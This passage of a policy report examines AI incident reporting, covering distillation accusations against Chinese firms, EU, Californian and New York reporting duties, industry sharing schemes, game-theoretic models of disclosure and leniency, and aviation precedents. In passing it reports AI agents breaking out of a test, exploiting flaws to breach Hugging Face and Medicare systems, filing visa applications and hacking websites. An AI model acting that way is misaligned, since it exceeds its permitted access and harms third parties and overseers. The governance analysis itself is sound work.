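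The US government adopted the accusation in April, and the White House planned to share intelligence on the copying with American companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the American models each firm had allegedly targeted and the ways the firms had disguised their requests, such as fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". DeepSeek, for example, had allegedly run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024.

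The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of directing them.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Its foreign ministry asked the United States to stop making false accusations and attributed China's progress to its own research (Rozen and Vicens (2026), *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but also said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a fully sympathetic report in the Chinese state-owned Global Times). The two governments therefore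 disagree about both what the companies did and whether it was wrong.

Account records, payment details and comparisons of the models' outputs might establish what the companies did. The American developers hold most of this evidence, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Publishing it would identify users and reveal how the developers detect copying. The second problem is serious because the advisory describes operators who switched automatically to another route whenever a developer blocked one. But without the evidence, outsiders can't check the attribution, and an innocent company could do little more than deny it.

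A shared register would have trouble with unproven accusations. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) first attributes the claim to US security agencies, but its next sentence refers to "this industrial-scale theft" as though it were an established fact. A register entry should keep the accusation, the evidence and the reply separate. A body that accepted reports of misuse would face this problem constantly, but it would rarely arise if the body recorded only unsafe behaviour reported by the developer responsible.

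### Duties to report to governments

The rules now differ in whom they bind, how fast a report must arrive and whether they apply yet.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, mostly to national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
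| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Their providers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
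| China's generative AI rules | AI service providers, to the authorities | No fixed number of days | Apply since August 2023 |

Article 73 is the best-known European duty, but it matters least at present. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. The postponed rules include those for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to have little to apply to until they take effect. The amendment also gives the AI Office a larger role. The office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider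 and receive serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

For frontier developers, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models is more important. It has applied since August 2025 and requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that does not sign has the same legal duty but must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

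In November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Such questions can uncover evidence that a developer did not think it had to report, so they usefully supplement a reporting threshold.

California initially requires developers to report only the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. The state exempts these reports from its public-records law and is to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York will give developers less time to report, and its fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

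Almost all these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the last days of August, a 15-day rule would not have made it send its 10 September warning any sooner. Only a duty to monitor could have led it to discover the breach earlier.

China acted earlier than the others but focused on content. According to Wei and Heim, its 2023 regulation requires providers to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about "illegal content". The regulation would not obviously cover an agent that broke out of a test without producing such content. China's general cybersecurity rules might cover it, and since November 2025 they have required most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours.

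Elsewhere, reporting duties often fall on parties that don't hold the developer's logs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies use AI. It covered provisions as of 30 July 2026 and recorded where a jurisdiction had none. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

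Reporting duties in these jurisdictions mostly use channels created under older regulations. They apply to organisations already supervised under those regulations, such as financial firms or online platforms, and not to the company that built the model. A bank can tell its regulator that an AI agent made unauthorised payments, but it can't supply the model's training history or say whether the same fault has appeared elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Gomez and colleagues found the same weaknesses in larger jurisdictions.

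Schwab and colleagues argue that these governments can close some of the gaps without waiting for a treaty. For instance, a country could require any company that sells an AI model there to name a contact for incidents. Forcing a foreign developer to hand over its logs would be much harder.

### What Washington is asking for

Most of the relevant evidence is in the United States, which has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, September 2026) found that the administration's framework for frontier models had no public standard for reporting incidents and that the industry had no formal process of its own.

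The White House accord of 29 September did not fill that gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Under the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the teams and auditors report to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers includes telling a government, a victim or another developer. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two audits might not produce comparable evidence.

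Two weeks later, after the visa applications came to light, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force called this a national security duty. But UA.News, citing Axios, reported that nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report.

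At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to develop a way for laboratories to give early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account that NDTV carried. It discussed no new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build the system. The task force's 120-day period for settling the government's approach ends in mid-February 2027. Its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said that mandatory reporting is under consideration. By early December, the only dates the White House had announced for the accord concerned auditors, internal teams, control standards and board committees (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*,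 2026).

A reporting system run from the defence department could protect secrets and move quickly in an emergency, but it would be a less natural source of information for other countries. Once American officials had added intelligence to a company's report, or classified it, the company might no longer be free to send the same facts to the Australian government. What other countries learn would depend heavily on whether the new system leaves developers free to notify foreign victims directly.

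### Exchange among companies

Companies already have a good routine for sharing one kind of evidence, software flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and the public learns of it afterwards. A June 2026 executive order set up a clearinghouse for such vulnerabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compares it to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected companies used the Claude Mythos model to find thousands of flaws and could fix them before they became public.

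The routine covers only part of what happens when an agent misbehaves. On 6 July OpenAI told a software maker about the flaw its agents had exploited, but that report did not have to mention the agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains why the routine fits agents badly. When a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no flaw to fix or list in a vulnerability catalogue. The useful information is a pattern of behaviour, which may not repeat exactly.

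The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement suits problems that only a few companies can act on, such as a new way to bypass safeguards that several models share. The Forum's small membership makes confidentiality easier but leaves out most potential victims, such as Hugging Face, which needed to hear from OpenAI regardless of what OpenAI might have told other developers.

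On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a broader plan called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia brought the alliance together, and it includes more than 120 technology organisations. Under the draft, companies would report security incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify any organisation affected. Participants would then analyse the incidents together, covering the model, its tools, the monitoring and the people involved. No single company could control the findings, which participants would turn into tests and guidance that others could use.

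On paper, this addresses several of the summer's failures. Prompt notice to affected organisations would have covered Medicare, and a review that included human operations could have examined the decision to continue the tests. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because a breach makes the news anyway, while an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails normally leaves no public trace.

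SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers have asked the wider community to help write the rules. Participation would be voluntary, and the aim is shared learning without blame or enforcement. Existing legal and contractual obligations would still apply, so a participant could not rely on SAFE for protection if a customer sued or a regulator demanded its files. The draft principles do not settle how much evidence a company must supply, which of the five levels of disclosure would be normal, or whether a government could join.

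### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim offer a way to compare all these arrangements. They reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries where accidents can be dangerous, including rail, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

- **Policy goal:** learning how to prevent harm, or holding somebody responsible for it.
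- **Who submits and who receives reports:** companies, employees, users, victims, outside organisations or governments.
- **Type of incident:** a matter of safety, of rights or of security.
- **How far the danger has developed:** a hazard is a flaw in the system, and a situation arises when the flaw meets an outside environment. After that come near misses and actual harm.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or mandatory reporting.
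- **Anonymity:** an open, confidential or anonymous reporter.
- **What follows a report:** sharing, public disclosure, an audit or action by a regulator.

California's system is mandatory and confidential, mostly covers incidents that caused actual harm, and can lead to fines. SAFE would also be confidential, but it would be voluntary, accept reports of near misses, and be meant for learning. The American task force has so far decided only who will receive reports and, loosely, what they should cover. Its goal is unclear, and the other choices are hard to make sensibly until it settles on one.

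The most contentious choice is the system's goal. One system could serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim find that few do, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate goals, which would also require someone to arrange how information moves between the systems.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, all sent to an independent body. This combination seems to suit AI better than any single channel, because the evidence of many incidents is spread across several places. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff supplied most of the reports that revealed new incidents, but patients,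 their families and the hospital's risk managers revealed others. They also caution that public databases of AI incidents often lack the detail needed to learn from a case, and that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, with little evidence from inside companies.

### Competition law and liability

Companies willing to share incident reports with competitors still need legal advice on what they may disclose. Competition law in the United States and the EU restricts agreements between competitors, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can itself create legal problems. For example, a report that an agent escaped through a badly configured server reveals little of commercial value, but adding that an unreleased model found the way out would show competitors how capable the next product is, and perhaps when to expect it. Companies can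 reduce the problem by delaying reports, summarizing them, or using an intermediary that combines reports from several companies, though a delay defeats the purpose of an urgent warning.

Agreeing on a response carries more antitrust risk than sharing facts. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exchanged lists of accounts suspected of distillation and then all cut off the same customers, a customer listed by mistake could call that a boycott. The security agencies' September advisory encourages companies to share intelligence across the industry, but it does not exempt them from antitrust law. The companies would be safer if they shared indicators and each decided for itself how to respond. This would also catch some mistakes, because a customer wrongly suspected by one company would not automatically be cut off by the others.

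In 2015, Congress gave companies limited protection from antitrust claims and lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks, through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which had an expiry date. Such a law easily covers a malicious network address but not an account of how staff ignored a warning about their own agent, so an AI exchange would probably need its own legal protection.

Liability affects what companies write down about incidents. A frank internal analysis can become strong evidence against the company in a lawsuit, so companies often put lawyers in charge of the inquiry to keep its findings privileged. Lawyers have good reason to prefer a short or spoken report. An outside body may then receive an account that is accurate but almost useless for preventing the next incident.

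The American task force may be creating this difficulty. At the meeting where they agreed to develop early warnings, participants also planned a committee, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. Clayton told developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That is a reasonable position on who should pay for the damage, but companies will write more guarded warnings until they know whether Michael's office will pass them to the committee.

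With full immunity, a company could escape the consequences of causing an incident by reporting it. A narrower form of non-punitive reporting could stop prosecutors and plaintiffs by law from using a report made in good faith, but still let them seek the logs behind it. The company would remain responsible for what its agent did, and would have less reason to leave awkward details out of its report.

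## Why companies and states report or stay silent

A legal shield for honest reports removes only one of the reasons to keep quiet. Suppose that a company or government already belongs to a reporting arrangement and has found an incident that it ought to report. If it considers only its own interests, it will report when:

help received + value of others' future reports + (chance of discovery × added penalty for concealment) > cost of reporting

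- Help received is what the recipients do for the reporter, such as containing an agent or tracing an attacker.
- The value of others' future reports includes only reports that the party would lose by staying silent. A report that it would get anyway gives it no reason to send one.
- The chance of discovery is the party's own estimate of how likely others are to learn what it kept back.
- The added penalty for concealment is everything a silent party would lose if others found out and would keep if they never did. This includes fines and lost trust, but also the embarrassment over the incident itself, which silence only postponed.
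- The cost of reporting covers staff time, lost customers, lawsuits, any punishment for the incident, and secrets that a rival could use.

The loss in market value after disclosure can be large. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) cites research in which companies lost an average of 2.1% within two days of announcing a security breach.

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm to a party from reporting is 10, the help it receives for reporting is 2, the value of others' reports is 3 and the penalty if its silence is discovered is 20. With a 20% chance of discovery, the help, the others' reports and the expected penalty add up to 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which is less than 10, so the party stays silent. With a 30% chance, they add up to 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, so it reports. The tipping point is 25%. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI developer,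 but the example shows that a fairly small change in the risk of discovery can reverse the decision.

Companies do not always behave this way. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face is easy to explain, because Hugging Face's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server. The Medicare case is harder to explain, because the Australian government had noticed nothing and OpenAI told it anyway, though late. Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed its agents' visa applications. That admission was probably less damaging, because the State Department had processed none of the forms and said that its systems were never compromised (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

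*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the purely profit-driven company as a kind of worst case. It calls this picture of companies implausible and warns that treating them this way can make them behave that way. But the public hears only about incidents that somebody reported or discovered, so the recent admissions cannot show how often companies keep quiet.

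### What different rules change

Non-punitive rules, confidentiality and independent detection affect different parts of the sum. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

| Rule | Help | Others' reports | Chance × penalty | Total | Cost of reporting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 9 | 10 | Silence |
| Independent detection improves | 2 | 3 | 30% × 20 = 6 | 11 | 10 | Report |
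| Reports are confidential | 1 | 3 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 8 | 7 | Report |
| No punishment for a reported incident | 2 | 3 | 20% × 20 = 4 | 9 | 7 | Report |
| No punishment for the incident or for hiding it | 2 | 3 | 20% × 5 = 1 | 6 | 7 | Silence |

A non-punitive rule makes reporting less risky, but it works only if concealment remains punishable. An amnesty that also covers parties that hid an incident reduces the risk of staying silent even more than the risk of reporting. People must also believe that they won't be punished for reporting. Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisal deters individuals from using even anonymous systems. They find a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, since these harmed nobody.

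Confidentiality protects a company's reputation and its secrets. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for having a trusted intermediary anonymise companies' private reports. But confidentiality also means that fewer people know about the problem and can help, so help falls to 1 in the table. The company also gets less credit for candour. The paper points out that regular sharing can show that an organisation finds and acknowledges its incidents, although it cannot show that the record is complete.

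Independent detection raises the chance of discovery without requiring any goodwill from the reporter. Victims, government testers and outside researchers all contribute to it. Since July, researchers have identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

A company can only report incidents it knows about, which makes a reporting duty hard to enforce. Laube and Böhme show that an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. If the law punishes only deliberate concealment, a company can protect itself by not looking, but if it punishes every missed report, it also punishes companies that looked carefully and found nothing. Their model predicts that regulators may struggle to set a penalty that leaves society better off, even under optimistic assumptions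 about how much reports reduce losses. A separate duty to monitor AI agents and keep logs would ease the problem, because an auditor can check whether a company looked without having to establish what it knew.

### Reciprocity in a pair and in a pool

A company that reports an incident bears most of the downsides, while everyone who learns from it benefits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) calls this "a classic collective action problem" because all developers might gain if everyone shared, but each has a reason not to, especially if it cannot trust its competitors to share too.

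Researchers had already studied the same problem in cybersecurity. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews 12 studies of threat sharing. The earlier ones model two firms, and later ones model many firms served by a trusted third party. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) gives a simple model for any number of firms, N. Each firm gains an amount G from every other firm that discloses its breaches, and loses an amount L if it discloses its own. If everyone discloses, each firm gets (N − 1)G − L. A firm that stays silent while the others disclose avoids the loss and gets (N − 1)G.

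Suppose, for illustration, that ten firms take part, and that each firm gains 2 from every other firm's disclosure (G) and loses 10 by making its own (L). If all ten disclose, each gets 18 − 10 = 8. A firm that stays silent while the other nine disclose gets 18. If all ten try to free-ride like this, nobody discloses and each gets nothing. In a single round, silence by every firm is the only stable outcome.

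Full disclosure is better than general silence when G, the value of a report to each recipient, is greater than L/(N − 1). If the reporter's loss, L, is 10, a report must be worth more than 10 to the other party in a pair, but only a little over 1 to each recipient among ten firms. A pool can therefore justify many reports that no pair would find worth exchanging, such as minor near misses, although Naghizadeh and Liu add that each further report is worth less if it overlaps with earlier ones. The temptation to stay silent does not change with the number of members, because a member that withholds a report always avoids the loss of 10.

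In a pair, a party that suspects its partner of withholding incidents can stop sharing, so each party's access to future reports depends on its own conduct. In a large pool, members cannot withhold their reports from one silent party without depriving everyone else as well. If the pool gives all members the same access whatever they contribute, the value of others' future reports no longer affects a party's decision to report. In the first example, a 30% chance of discovery would then give only 2 + 0 + 6 = 8, and the party would stay silent until the chance rose above 40%.

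An information-sharing pool can restore firms' incentive to disclose by making access depend on contribution. Naghizadeh and Liu examine two ways to do this when firms deal with each other repeatedly. Either an independent monitor publishes its assessment of how fully each firm discloses, or the firms use a shared platform to exchange their private views on who is complying. In both cases, firms that care enough about the future can sustain almost full disclosure, even though the assessments are sometimes wrong.

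The model assumes that an observer will recognise concealment more than half the time. That seems optimistic for AI incidents, given that Australia's agencies missed the Medicare breach. The method can still work when observers are less reliable, as long as firms look more suspicious when they conceal than when they disclose. But the penalties then have to be larger, and some will fall on honest members.

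Any such rule would be fairer if it assessed how complete a member's reporting is instead of counting its reports. Counting would punish a careful developer with few incidents and reward one that padded its record with trivial cases. The pool could reserve detailed analyses and new tests for members that contribute, but it should send urgent warnings to everyone, because the people in danger may be a silent company's customers.

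When two parties share reports reciprocally, one may retaliate against a partner that simply had no incidents to report, which can lead both to share less and less. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness to prevent this. They also argue that very rapid AI progress could make cooperation more like a one-off exchange than a long relationship, which would weaken any threat to stop sharing later. Reciprocity also requires each party to have something the other wants. Australia, for example, had no incident reports that it could withhold from OpenAI. Between a developer and its victims, the incentive to share has to come mainly from help, penalties or a sense of obligation.

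### Leniency and punishment

In the economic argument for leniency, people who confess receive a reduced penalty rather than an amnesty. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) models people who choose whether to commit a harmful act and then whether to confess it. A person confesses if the sanction for a reported act is no greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the sanction for an unreported one. With a 30% chance of a fine of 20, the expected fine is 6, so people will confess if the fine for a reported act is 6 or slightly less. Anyone considering the act still expects to pay about 6, so deterrence is essentially unchanged. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess.

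For AI, this supports reducing fines for those who report. A full amnesty would remove the fine as a reason to take care in the first place. The reduction might need to be fairly large, because reporting also brings lawsuits and bad publicity, and the help and reciprocity offered in return may not make up for them.

A company might try to collect the discount for reporting by describing a serious incident as a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a second model, which has several degrees of harm. The authority most often checks people who admit nothing, never checks those who admit the most serious act, and gives the maximum penalty to anyone it catches lying. An AI monitoring body with few investigators could likewise spend more of its time checking companies that report suspiciously few incidents.

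Individuals and companies may also deserve different treatment. In a model of corporate crime, Angelucci and Han find that full amnesty can be the best policy for employees who report their own misconduct, while employers should get only a partial reduction in penalties. At a frontier developer, each engineer who could safely speak up would also make the company's misconduct more likely to be discovered. With amnesty, the employees who advised on 27 June that OpenAI's test could continue would have had less to fear from telling an outside body about it later.

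Without a penalty for concealment, the benefits of reporting may be too small to outweigh the losses. In the first example, help and reciprocity come to 5, against a loss of 10. There is also some evidence that compulsory reporting prevents harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. These results suggest that companies respond to enforceable duties and exploit loopholes in them, but they come from one kind of incident with identifiable victims, so the size of the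 effect may not carry over to AI agents.

Existing fines alone are probably too small to make companies report incidents. California's law applies its disclosure duties to AI companies with over $500 million in revenue, as CNA notes, so its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any such company's revenue. Federal law may be a stronger incentive. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue a company that misrepresented its safety by concealing known weaknesses. A listed company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But neither rule clearly requires a company to disclose an AI model's alarming behaviour in a test that harmed nobody.

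The American government tried both warnings and relief from liability within weeks. In October 2026 its AI task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. Clayton, its chair, said the public wants to know the government is "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In November the task force asked federal agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Officials thought the agencies' older standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing important information, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg.

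A company's lawyers would find several gaps in that offer. It is only a recommendation to agencies, and an investigation could easily outlast a 12-month window. The Justice Department has also set up a task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to write guidance on prosecutions (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). And an American agency cannot promise leniency on behalf of Australia. This is a problem for a multilateral body, because each government that receives a report might prosecute. In a bilateral exchange, a company needs a reliable promise from only one government, unless that government passes the report on.

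On balance, the evidence favours heavy penalties for hiding a serious incident, reduced penalties for reporting one, and none for reporting a near miss. An authority that starts with a general amnesty will find it hard to add penalties for hiding serious incidents later.

### Leading developers, governments and accusers

The model assumes that each party finds others' reports useful. A leading developer may meet new failures before anyone else, so it would reveal a lot by reporting and learn little from its rivals' reports. If reporting cost it 14 and others' reports were worth only 1 to it, the benefit of reporting would be 9 at a 30% chance of discovery, and it would stay silent until that chance exceeded 55%. Wei and Heim see competition as a barrier to voluntary reporting in AI. Naghizadeh and Liu describe a firm that keeps a defence to itself because an attack on a competitor might bring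 it new customers.

A large lead could also make a company more willing to share. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the front-runners are close together, because each then gains more if only the other cooperates. They note that bargaining can help when cooperation would create value overall but leave one party worse off. Governments could offer a leading developer something its rivals cannot, such as intelligence about attackers, in return for its reports.

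States differ from companies mainly in the penalty they face for concealing an incident. Hardly anyone can fine a government, so the main risk is lost trust. If that loss counts as 5 instead of 20, even certain discovery gives 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, which is not enough to favor reporting. Reporting may also do a state more harm, because it can show adversaries which systems are weak and what the country's intelligence services can see. A government that fears looking incompetent may avoid learning about incidents at all. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that regulators sometimes prefer not to solicit reports that could reflect badly on them.

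One strong reason for a government to report an accident is to prevent another country from mistaking it for an attack. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* bases its argument mainly on this danger, and expects reporting between the two countries to be most feasible if it is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. In the model, avoiding retaliation counts as help. If it raised help from 2 to 6, a state facing a penalty of 5 and a 30% chance of discovery would reach 10.5 and report. The other country still has to believe the explanation. A government that had attacked deliberately might also blame an AI agent acting on its own, so a denial would do little to convince it without logs or other evidence.

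The incentives reverse when a company or state reports someone else's conduct. The report mostly harms the accused, and the accuser may see damage to a rival as a benefit, so it has reason to report even on weak evidence. A platform where members rate each other's honesty is particularly vulnerable to such reports. The monitoring body could ask for evidence, hear the accused before circulating the claim and penalise knowingly false accusations. It would have to allow for honest mistakes, and a victim in Hugging Face's position should be able to report an incident without naming a culprit.

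The strongest objection to leniency is its effect on victims. In Kaplow and Shavell's simplest model, the ideal sanction for a reported act is lower than the harm, because deterrence costs money. That may be efficient for society, but if the sanction were the only source of compensation, victims would bear part of the loss so that the authorities could learn about it. One answer is to waive fines but keep the developer liable for repairs and compensation. Clayton described something close to this in the visa case. He said officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence.

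Compensation still adds to the cost of reporting, and for a very harmful incident it could outweigh every other factor in a developer's decision whether to report. Insurance or a common industry fund could spread that cost, but might make each developer less careful. If reports are confidential, victims may never learn of an incident and so be unable to claim compensation. A developer should therefore have to tell the people it harmed before it receives any leniency.

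## What reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and public health show

People in aviation, nuclear power and public health have faced these incentives for decades. All three fields have rules for reporting failures to outsiders, and their records show when people follow or ignore those rules. Members of the treaty that bans biological weapons are also supposed to send yearly declarations, but many never do.

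| System | What to report | Who receives it | What protects the reporter | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Unsafe events and hazards (voluntary) | NASA, the American space agency | Removal of names; limited immunity from aviation penalties | Nobody |
| Annex 13, the world rules on air accidents | Accidents and serious incidents (mandatory) | Countries connected with the aircraft; usually the UN's aviation agency | No-blame inquiry; limits on the use of statements and cockpit recordings | The UN agency audits states but cannot fine them |
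| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Accidents that may send significant radiation abroad (mandatory) | Affected countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Confidentiality, if the sender asks for it | No inspectors, but other countries can measure radiation |
| International Health Regulations | Events that may become an international health emergency (mandatory) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | Limits on what WHO publishes and on other countries' travel and trade restrictions | WHO can follow up unofficial reports |
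| Biological Weapons Convention declarations | Laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks (yearly) | A small UN office, for all members | Each state decides whether the public may read its declaration | Nobody |

### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

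The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. NASA has run it since April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA uses NASA mainly because NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA still pays for the system and grants immunity to people who report.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. While the report still carries a name, an analyst can telephone the reporter with questions. The staff then remove every identifying detail, return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original so that nobody can obtain it later. This protects the reporter very well, but it would be a poor way to handle the logs of an AI agent, which an investigator may need to read again a year later.

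The immunity is narrow. The FAA can still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

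Pilots can therefore claim the immunity after nearly hitting a mountain, but not after a crash. To qualify, people must also report quickly and have a clean record.

Pilots and others now typically send NASA more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and the total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has used these reports to issue over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act, but after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. Other reports contributed to a 1981 American rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

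NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The totals do not measure how dangerous flying is either, because people choose whether to report. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic. The numbers do show that many people will admit mistakes when someone other than the regulator reads their reports and the regulator gives them something in return.

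Even so, a single channel misses many incidents. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots submitted 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and mechanics submitted 260. Wei and Heim note that the FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of staff. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. One central system supplies most of those reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff add details to many collisions that someone else has already reported.

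### Several countries in one investigation

An airliner designed in one country may belong to an airline in a second and crash in a third. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has had common rules for investigating such crashes since 1951. Under the current edition, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), an investigation's sole aim is to prevent accidents, and courts must deal with blame separately. Each state must have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator.

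The duty to investigate extends to serious incidents, at least for aircraft above 2,250 kg. Annex 13 defines these as events with a high probability of an accident, and says they differ from accidents "only in the result". It treats near misses much more firmly than any AI law does.

An investigation runs roughly as follows:

1. **Notification.** The country where the event happened notifies the countries where the aircraft is registered, operated, designed and built, and for most larger aircraft ICAO as well. It must not hold the message back because some details are missing.
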